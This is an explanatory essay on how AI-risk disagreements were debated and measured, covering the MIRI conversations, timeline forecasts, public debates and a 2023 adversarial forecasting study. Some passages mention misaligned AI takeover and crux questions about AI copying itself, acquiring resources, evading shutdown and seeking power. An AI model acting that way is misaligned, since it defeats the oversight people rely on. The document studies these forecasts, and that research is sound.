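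They also tried to agree on how to measure AI itself. Christiano suggested tracking how well AI can advance AI research without human help, an ability he expected to improve continuously. Yudkowsky asked whether any such measure would have captured the change people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra made the most practical proposal. They would choose a basket of performance tests and bet on how many would break upward, within two or three years, from the trend that links a model's size to its score. She offered to find someone to do the legwork. Yudkowsky predicted that this would fail because he and Christiano each believed that their own view fitted the present world, so both would forecast by extending existing trends. If he pointed to a trend that he thought favoured him, Christiano would agree that it would continue. He also expected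 trends on published tests to hold because developers aim at the tests.

Cotra replied that they disagreed on a related point, since she understood Yudkowsky to be saying that people wouldn't find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3, while Christiano expected the trends to continue. Yudkowsky agreed in principle that people's sense of a system's intelligence was harder to game than a test, but he was pessimistic that they could agree on terms for a bet. This looks like their best chance at one, since OpenAI released GPT-4 about eighteen months later, in March 2023. At another point Yudkowsky wondered about letting Christiano and Shulman direct his $6,000 retirement account, so that he would at least notice if their way of thinking made money.

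After many hours, the search had produced little more than two forecasts about when AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was hard to find more because Christiano's view allowed for jumps in neglected fields and Yudkowsky's allowed for smooth trends until AGI arrived, so most of what anyone could measure by 2024 would be compatible with both views.

### Whether a view can earn credit without near-term forecasts

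Yudkowsky's defenders think that critics have misread this failure. They argue that the end state is easier to predict than the path to it. A physicist in 1900 could have argued that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, but could not have said when, or what rockets would look like five years before the launch. Yudkowsky claimed no special knowledge of the next few years, while Christiano claimed some because he expected progress to be smooth. So, in their view, the natural bet was for Christiano to list many specific predictions and for Yudkowsky to bet, at least weakly, against the whole list.

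One critic replied that this leaves Christiano taking all the risk, with no agreed rule for scoring Yudkowsky. A view that makes no near-term predictions, or only predicts that things will be hard to predict, can't gain support from near-term events. In the comments on the log by Christiano and colleagues, a reader gave the same reason for Christiano's irritation. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised people who thought like Christiano, and the reader argued that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for that, he should have been ready to say in advance what would surprise them next.

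The critics are wrong about Yudkowsky's forecast itself, because someone can have good grounds for predicting an outcome without having any for predicting the path to it. But they are right about the credit he can claim, because he cited events along the path as evidence. He said that GPT-3's ability to generalise had vindicated him against Hanson, and he presented EfficientZero as a refutation of Christiano. Such events support his view only if he gave them a higher probability than his opponents did, and in that case it must also count against him when they don't occur.

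Some invented numbers show how the scoring would work. Suppose Christiano thinks that each of ten research areas has a 10% chance of a big jump this year, and Yudkowsky thinks 30%. Each jump favours Yudkowsky by 3 to 1, and each quiet area favours Christiano by 9 to 7. If one area jumps and nine don't, the total is

3 × (7/9)⁹ ≈ 0.31

so the year's evidence favours Christiano by about 3 to 1, even though the only dramatic event went Yudkowsky's way. With three jumps it would favour Yudkowsky by between 4 and 5 to 1. Christiano made this point about EfficientZero without the arithmetic: Yudkowsky couldn't win much by citing single events to which Christiano gave a 10% chance, unless he also counted the "90% of boring stuff".

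### The cruxes people named afterwards

When MIRI published the last log in March 2022, it invited questions, and participants and readers tried to say what the disagreement had been about. One reader asked why it mattered, since nearly everyone involved seemed to put the chance of disaster above 5%, which is already enough to justify working on safety. Bensinger replied that worrying about AI is only a small step, because many decisions depend on how hard alignment is and in what way it is hard. The comments under *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* contain at least six possible cruxes.

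| Question | Who raised it | How people differed |
|---|---|---|
| What produces intelligence, and does it bring dangerous planning with it? | Shah | Yudkowsky thinks it does by default; Ngo and Shah are less convinced |
| Can developers find a way to align AI that costs little extra? | Shah | Shah's plan depends on everyone using one; he expected Yudkowsky to say that we die first |
| Will institutions respond sensibly? | Raymond Arnold, a reader | Shah expected regulation to help on balance; Yudkowsky expected governments not to prepare or coordinate |
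| Could many safe AIs hold off one dangerous AI? | Steve Byrnes, a reader | Bensinger thought that the attacker has the advantage; another reader thought that the threat of retaliation could deter it |
| How far should anyone trust a very general idea? | Ngo | Yudkowsky rests much more on such ideas than Ngo does |
| Should a forecaster reason from one main storyline or from many possible futures? | Matthew Gray, a reader | Yudkowsky often speaks of his "mainline"; Christiano and Shah think in probabilities over many futures |

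Shah said that learning more about how institutions behave would shift his forecast somewhat, but that how intelligence works mattered far more. Institutions had already come up in the debate about takeoff, since slow progress helps only if people use the time. In his essay, Christiano pictured a world alarmed about AI. Yudkowsky compared this with Covid, when he thought governments had let the drug regulator proceed at its usual pace and failed to build enough vaccine factories, even though they were alarmed.

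The question about storylines rests on Yudkowsky's claim that hopeful people combine attractive features without checking that they fit together. One commenter compared this to imagining a number that is both even and odd. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so a careless person might multiply the two fractions and conclude that a quarter are both, when in fact none are. If hopeful plans for AI work like this, people will overrate their chances until they describe at least one success in full detail.

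Shah accepted the example and gave another. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the same careless method gives one in eight as the share that are both, when the right answer is one in four. Treating features as independent can therefore make a plan look too unlikely as well as too likely. He pointed to OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. Observers had listed many abilities it would need and thought it improbable that one algorithm could have them all, but a fairly standard training method was enough. Shah's reply shows that this kind of error doesn't always favour optimists, though Yudkowsky could still be right that it usually does in alignment.

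### Who changed their mind

Participants reported small changes in their views. Christiano revised his estimate of AlphaZero's lead. In September Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He associated that view with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who seemed to have predicted something like GPT-3. Ngo and Yudkowsky also record his caveat that this wasn't enough to convince him that a vastly larger GPT would match a human. In October Yudkowsky posted a link to a further result and called it "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer".

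Ngo withdrew a claim that rule-following comes naturally to minds, saying he had put it far too generally. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, followed the first session as a spectator and said he had learned a few new things, such as how much human intelligence might owe to the small amount of knowledge that genes can carry. None of this led anyone to change sides.

By the end, Ngo doubted that more debate with Yudkowsky would help, since it would probably run into the same disagreement over general ideas. He suggested that people try to understand Yudkowsky's way of thinking well enough to work out his conclusions themselves, and then look for clearer cruxes. Christiano attributed the trouble to moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think and large differences in how they communicate. He still felt that Yudkowsky was "overselling" his way of thinking about the future, the concern that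 had drawn Christiano into the conversation.

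## Published dialogues and debates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the LessWrong team added a tool to the site for holding written exchanges like the 2021 conversations. A user invites one or more people into a shared document, where participants can see one another typing and start drafting replies before the others have finished. Anyone who edits a partner's words needs the partner's approval.

According to *Announcing Dialogues*, the team hoped people would find it easier to explain their view of the world to one particular person than to readers in general. *New LessWrong feature* describes a page the team added later, where users tick the names of people they would like to talk to. Users can see that someone has ticked them only if they have ticked that person too.

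### Forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong used the tool to bring together three people who had each spent hundreds of hours thinking about when AI will transform the world. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, contains the resulting three hours of written discussion. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, so that everyone would be forecasting the same thing. The median forecasts were 4 years from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years from Cotra, and 40 years from Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch.

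Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. They estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when developers would have that much, treating better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Cotra had once thought AI would need a lot of practice on long tasks, where feedback can take months, while Kokotajlo expected nearly all the training to be on short tasks, such as predicting the next piece of text. By the time of the dialogue, Cotra mostly agreed with him.

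Cotra still expected a longer wait because the models of 2023 were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically when given unusual inputs. They had also led to fewer useful products than she had expected. She thought developers could overcome these problems, but only with larger models or a lot of tedious engineering. Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated the tedious engineering, but he thought it would add a few years at most.

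Their medians also exaggerated how much they disagreed. In 2023 companies could make training runs much larger just by spending more, but within a few years they would need new chip factories and progress would slow. Someone who expects AI to arrive before the slowdown will give an early date, while someone who expects it to need slightly more progress than that will give a much later one. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would arrive before the slowdown, and Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Cotra remarked that such a gap is hard to argue about, because one modest piece of evidence that only one person has seen could account for it.

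Erdil's reason was more general. He gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think this kind of model had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait.

Doubting the method was enough to move Erdil's median decades later, even without any dispute about chips or algorithms. Cotra's forecast puts half its probability in the first 13 years, so if Erdil gives it half his weight, it contributes only a 25% chance over those years. He spread the rest of his probability over a very long period, giving a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175.

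They also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil and Cotra would multiply a forecast by some factor, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a project step by step, but that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend in computer chips to allow for surprises. Erdil thought adding a fixed number of years was a poor method without a special reason.

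### What they agreed would count as evidence

The most promising crux was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a very different setting. Humans, for example, evolved to hunt on the savannah but can run companies. The participants imagined an AI that had trained on platform games and visual novels and then, after an hour's practice, could play a shooting game of a kind it had never seen. Erdil said such a demonstration in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the others. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't consider transfer a crux for himself, because he thought AI could speed up AI research without it.

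But neither Cotra nor Erdil expected to see much transfer soon, so their disagreement was about what would happen without it. Cotra thought developers could train a system directly to do AI research, much as evolution gave grizzly bears an instinct for catching salmon. Erdil expected odd weaknesses to keep turning up whenever companies tried to replace people with such systems.

Kokotajlo then wrote a quick scenario in six stages, ending with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He asked everyone what probability they would give to AGI by 2027 if each stage came true in turn.

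| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
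| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

A good part of Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% in the last row came from one ambiguous phrase. The jump multiplies his odds by about 44, while the same event only roughly doubles Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. When Cotra questioned him about it, it turned out that he had pictured an AI that could run an entire laboratory. He said that if it could do only the research, he might move a little or not at all. Nobody would have noticed the ambiguity if they had given only their starting forecasts.

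Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that his median forecast placed the events about a year later. He and others have repeated the exercise several times. Participants told them that writing their own scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so later versions mostly dropped the discussion.

### How the three forecasts moved

In early 2025 all three posted updates on the same page about what had changed. Cotra had funded several tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tests in two to three years, but it seemed on course to do so in half that time. Her forecast was now close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who placed himself near the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's, which works out to roughly seven years.

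She held back because she had expected to have an assistant by then that could book her flights and do simple shopping, but she still didn't have one. She wrote that if she had got both the assistant and the fast progress on tests, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's.

Erdil shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, citing AI companies' revenue in particular. In his 2023 median scenario, individual AI laboratories would earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. Greenblatt pointed out that, at the current rate of growth, OpenAI would reach that level in about three. By April 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years (Erdil 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*).

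Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in early 2025, but he moved it to a later date that year and then to an earlier one in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group he leads, reports that he expects an "automated coder" in mid-2028 instead of late 2029, his previous forecast. An AI system meets this bar when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a lower bar than replacing nearly all remote work, so the date is not directly comparable to his 2023 forecast.

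Cotra has since concluded that she was too cautious again. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was already estimated to do so at tasks of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. She also stood by a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, meaning that a company could fire all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed.

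The forecasts moved, and Erdil's and Cotra's moved towards Kokotajlo's. But the three attributed the changes to test results, revenue and their own experience of AI products, and none of them credited an argument from the dialogue. No one said that AI had passed the video-game test, the clearest evidence they had agreed on. The dialogue was still useful because it recorded what each of them expected, so they could later say exactly where they had been wrong.

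### The Munk Debate

A staged debate gives speakers much less reason to look for a crux. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

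In the Munk debate on AI, audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, as the winners because the side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

This result is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many people replied, and those who did may have differed from those who voted at the start. A net shift of three points also doesn't show how many people changed their opinions, although a summary from Munk Debates (2023) states that only 3% of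 the audience did. If 20% had switched one way and 17% the other, the net shift would have been the same.

Von Wendt, who strongly favours Bengio and Tegmark's side, compared the speakers' positions and found that the motion's two opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. Evidence that superhuman AI was five years away would have undermined her case but not his. Double crux would have required a separate discussion with each of them, but in the debate either argument could win votes against the motion. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's outright dismissal helped LeCun because it made him look moderate in comparison.

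The motion also gave no probability, so a listener who thought the chance was 1% could reasonably have voted either way. According to Von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it with the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

Short speeches also favour arguments that the audience already knows. Mitchell said that people have always feared new technology and that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and listeners could follow both points without any background. Her opponents needed time to explain why an intelligent system might pursue harmful goals. Mitchell also said that a superintelligent AI would not misunderstand what people want. A commenter on Von Wendt's post thought her opponents had missed the obvious answer, that such an AI could understand what people want and not care.

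Another commenter, a skeptic, thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but shifted towards Bengio because they had only made arguments the commenter already knew and accepted. Bengio corrected a figure in the comments. Von Wendt had listed 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, but it was the chance of superhuman AI, taken from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

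### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

By 2025 the widest public split was between people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years and people who expected it to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. Cotra had already encountered the second view from skeptics, such as those behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. In her early-2025 comments on the timelines dialogue, she wrote that these skeptics think AI is too unreliable and risky for people to use it for much, so its effects will take far longer to appear. She had been fairly dismissive of this argument, but it now matched her own experience, since she still used search engines much more than language models.

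Kokotajlo was unmoved, because he had always expected AI to be unreliable in the near term and thought the best systems would become reliable once AI had sped up its own development. Cotra replied that most people expect a technology to become a little useful, then more useful, long before it becomes powerful enough to kill them. If they are right, and superintelligence was going to arrive in 2027, there should have been decent personal assistants in 2024. She put herself between the people who firmly believe this and Kokotajlo, who hardly believes it.

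Both camps published long statements of their views in April 2025. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Lifland later said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did.

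Cotra and Narayanan discussed the difference that year in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Narayanan stressed that the outside world limits AI progress, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and AI has to prove itself in real use. Cotra was more concerned that progress inside AI companies could outrun those limits.

*Asterisk* also published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests soon, but thought it might keep failing at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that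 nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for any company trying to automate AI research in secret.

The five authors did well by Sabien's standard of accepting the same if-then statements. They still disagreed about how AI progresses. Kokotajlo's group expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual improvement like that which followed electricity and the internet. Their statement set out views they already shared, so it does not show that either side had changed its position.

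Both camps can cite events in 2026 to support their views. In April, AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the speed in "AI 2027", which would put the automated coder in 2028. That pace is slower than the scenario's but far faster than change over decades.

### Studies of many people's views

Conversations between two or three people can't show how common their cruxes are. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean found more opposition to it than he had expected. He asked for each person's views at only one point in time, so the study couldn't record whether anyone changed their mind.

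FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how well-known forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, have changed their predictions. It covers those who have published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Between 2023 and 2025, most moved their dates earlier. Several then moved them to later dates during 2025, and everyone who gave a new date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

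So forecasters with very different starting points often moved in the same direction at about the same time, which suggests they were reacting to the same news. Moving in the same direction doesn't necessarily bring them closer together. The FutureSearch author also noticed a problem with his own forecast. He felt he knew which way it would move next, but a consistent forecaster who knew that would already have changed the forecast.

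## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: participants, procedure and forecasts

The 2023 study followed up the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), half of the tournament's 170 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on the risks it covered. They debated 59 questions about long-run risks to humanity and typically spent dozens of hours on them. Superforecasters and experts began in separate online groups.

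The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but the two sides barely changed each other's minds about AI. The experts' median forecast was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures for nuclear and biological risks, though Rosenberg and colleagues report that the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about nearer events. For example, the experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

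Some readers of the results suspected that the tournament had not been a fair test of debate, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and wondered whether even the AI experts might be "people who make robot arms or something". Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI. Damien Laird wrote that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Other readers blamed the experts, who they thought spent too much time with people who shared their outlook.

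A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives Alexander's complaint some support. It found that many highly skilled machine learning experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show that reading changes anyone's mind. Testing that requires giving skeptics the arguments and checking whether their views change.

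### Who took part and what they did

The institute recruited its eleven skeptics from the tournament. All of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts.

For the concerned group, the institute wanted people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the eleven people it chose also had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

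The work lasted from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics spent longer partly because they had to do extra reading on AI risk, including Karnofsky's blog series *The Most Important Century*. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's research agency ARIA. Skeptics also chose to spend more time on their forecasts and on writing out their reasons.

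Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and intervened a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and left a few pairs to talk alone.

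Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers picked about eleven of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. There were 33 of these quick questions. The organisers also wrote four stricter ones, on which participants spent about an hour each:

- Will AI cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first?
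- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030?
- Will evaluators conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown?
- Will world output grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070?

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The institute used these estimates to calculate how much each question mattered to each participant.

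### The question they were forecasting

The study's central question was "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" The study defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which the population stays below one million people or the economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years.

AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Half the panel would work on global health and wellbeing, and half on long-run risks to humanity. It does not count as a catastrophe if all humans choose to become digital beings.

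This definition covers some events that people may not think of as an AI takeover. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the answer could be yes even though the AI had no aims of its own. The definition also leaves out some outcomes that most people would consider terrible. If an AI permanently seized control of the world but kept ten million people alive, the answer would still be no as long as the economy stayed above the limit.

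People might therefore give very different answers only because they disagree about whether a few people would survive. To check this, the institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptic group. The skeptics' figure is ten times their forecast of existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone did matter to them. But disagreement about a few survivors can't explain the remaining gap of 31 percentage points between the groups.

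### How the forecasts moved

The group forecasts below come from the institute's 2024 report. A peer-reviewed article on the study, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
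| Skeptic group, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptic group, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Two of these figures need correcting. The individual final forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the concerned group average 23.4%, slightly below the mean in their table. The skeptic with the lowest starting forecast mistyped it and had meant one in a million, or 0.0001%.

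Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, five kept them the same and nobody raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing error.

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. That fall is weak evidence of a general shift. With eleven people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The same person held sixth place in the concerned group at the start and at the end, and moved from 25% to 20%. If that person had not moved, the group's median would not have changed. More than half of the fall in the group's mean came from another participant, who dropped from 60% to 30%.

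The skeptics' forecasts didn't move in a clear direction either. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell because the two most worried skeptics became less worried. Several participants on both sides gave reasons for changing their forecasts that had little to do with the other side's arguments, such as the public reaction to the new GPT-4.

The medians also don't show how much forecasts varied within each group. The skeptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, whereas the two group medians differed by a factor of about 170. The least worried member of the concerned group ended at 2.4%, so that person and the most worried skeptic were far closer to each other than to many people in their own groups.

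### Whether each side understood the other

If people disagree because they misunderstand each other, they should struggle to state the other side's case. In a survey at the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then grouped similar answers. The first table shows the skeptics' own arguments for low risk alongside the concerned group's version of them.

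| Skeptics' own arguments | The concerned group's account |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for too much without real examples | The arguments for risk are mostly theoretical |
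| People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies and may be able to stop dangerous AI |
| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No matching entry |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No matching entry |

The second table does the same for the arguments for high risk. A base rate is how often similar things have happened in the past.

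| Concerned group's own arguments | The skeptics' account |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No matching entry |
| Base rates are little help with a technology this new | Base rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast and still on a steep path | Progress has been fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
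| Alignment is hard, and nobody knows how to achieve it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies and others careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No matching entry | A powerful technology that people understand poorly is risky in itself |

The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to list a precautionary argument, that people should be very careful about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. A skeptic can accept this argument and keep a forecast of 0.1%, because it doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely.

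Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups could generally summarise the other side well. The tables mostly support this conclusion, but some important entries are missing. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list.

The missing argument reverses the skeptics' favourite one. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained on the forum that skeptics list the events that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while Teshi's side does the same with the events that would have to happen for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the product is about 3%, which is the chance of extinction on the first method and the chance of survival on the second. Without this argument, someone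 could know every other one in the table and still not see how anyone gets to 60%.

The skeptics at least had a chance to hear the argument, since concerned participants made it on the forum and in a call. But the report quotes only one concerned participant who listed it in the survey, so most of the group may not have considered it one of their three best. The concerned group's omission of timing is also less serious than it looks, because two of its members praised the skeptics' point elsewhere in the survey that businesses would take a long time to adopt AI.

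The test was fairly lenient, because the organisers judged whether the summaries matched and did not ask participants to mark the other side's account of their views. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants said the same of the skeptics. Three concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied. Some people on each side said the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. One skeptic, writing as a concerned participant to summarise the case for high risk, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

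The report describes its evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement as "moderate" in the summary but "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The study makes it hard to believe that the skeptics gave low forecasts because they had never heard the case for AI risk. But as the report acknowledges, it doesn't rule out that someone could need more than eight weeks to grasp an unfamiliar way of thinking.

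Scholars who run such projects also commonly gain understanding without changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects, who most often described a deeper understanding of the problem without a clear winner. All of them had finished their collaborations, though, so the survey missed any pairs who had abandoned theirs.

### What the sample can and can't show

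The way participants were recruited probably made persuasion look harder than it usually is. Every skeptic had already spent months in a tournament where people debated AI risk, and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. Anyone the debates had persuaded would not have qualified. Most of the concerned group worked on AI risk or close to it, so they too had already met many of the objections. People who are new to the subject, or who put the chance of extinction at 5%, might respond quite differently to eight weeks of discussion.

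The two groups also differed in background. All the concerned participants were experts, and nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. If the skeptics put less trust in theoretical arguments, that could be part of why they doubt AI risk, or just a habit from forecasting elections and wars. A study that also recruited concerned superforecasters and more skeptical AI researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations. The superforecasters' record isn't enough to decide which group to believe, because the questions in one large comparison that established their accuracy stayed open for an average of 214 days, whereas the question in this collaboration stays open for 77 years.

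Open Philanthropy paid for the study and also had an unusually large part in it. Its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts and suggested reading for the skeptics, and one of the question sessions was with one of its specialists. This was reasonable, because critics of the tournament had said that it lacked people who could make a good case for AI risk. But the concerned group may therefore represent one network of researchers who know and read each other. Nothing in the results suggests that they were biased in the funder's favour, because the people its staff had recommended failed to persuade the skeptics.

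The unequal hours matter most for the other half of the critics' complaint, that experts rarely talk to thoughtful skeptics. The skeptics had assigned reading and sessions with specialists from the other side, while the concerned experts had no equivalent and put in less than half the time. So the study was a fairly thorough test of whether the case for risk would change skeptics' minds, but a much less thorough test of whether the case against it would persuade the concerned experts.

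The collaboration also had no comparison group. During those eight weeks, governments and the public began to take AI risk more seriously, and some participants changed their forecasts as a result. To measure the effect of the conversations, the institute would have needed similar people who followed the same news for two months without talking to the other side.

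## How the study's crux questions stand against later events

Nearly all the questions in the 2023 study run until 2030, so events up to October 2026 allow only a partial check. The table covers seven of the questions. In each pair of figures, the concerned group's median comes first and the skeptic group's second. The "if yes" and "if no" columns give the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 that each group would expect if the answer to the question were yes or no.

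| Question | Chance of "yes", as forecast in 2023 | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% | Open |
| Will a developer try to disable a $10 million system after it seeks power? | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 17.8% / 0.12% | Disputed, arguably met |
| Will the US require testing before deployment? | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% | Not met so far |
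| Can AI reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs? | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% | Open |
| Will AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% | Claimed, not settled |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% | Open until a 2030 survey |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% | Open |

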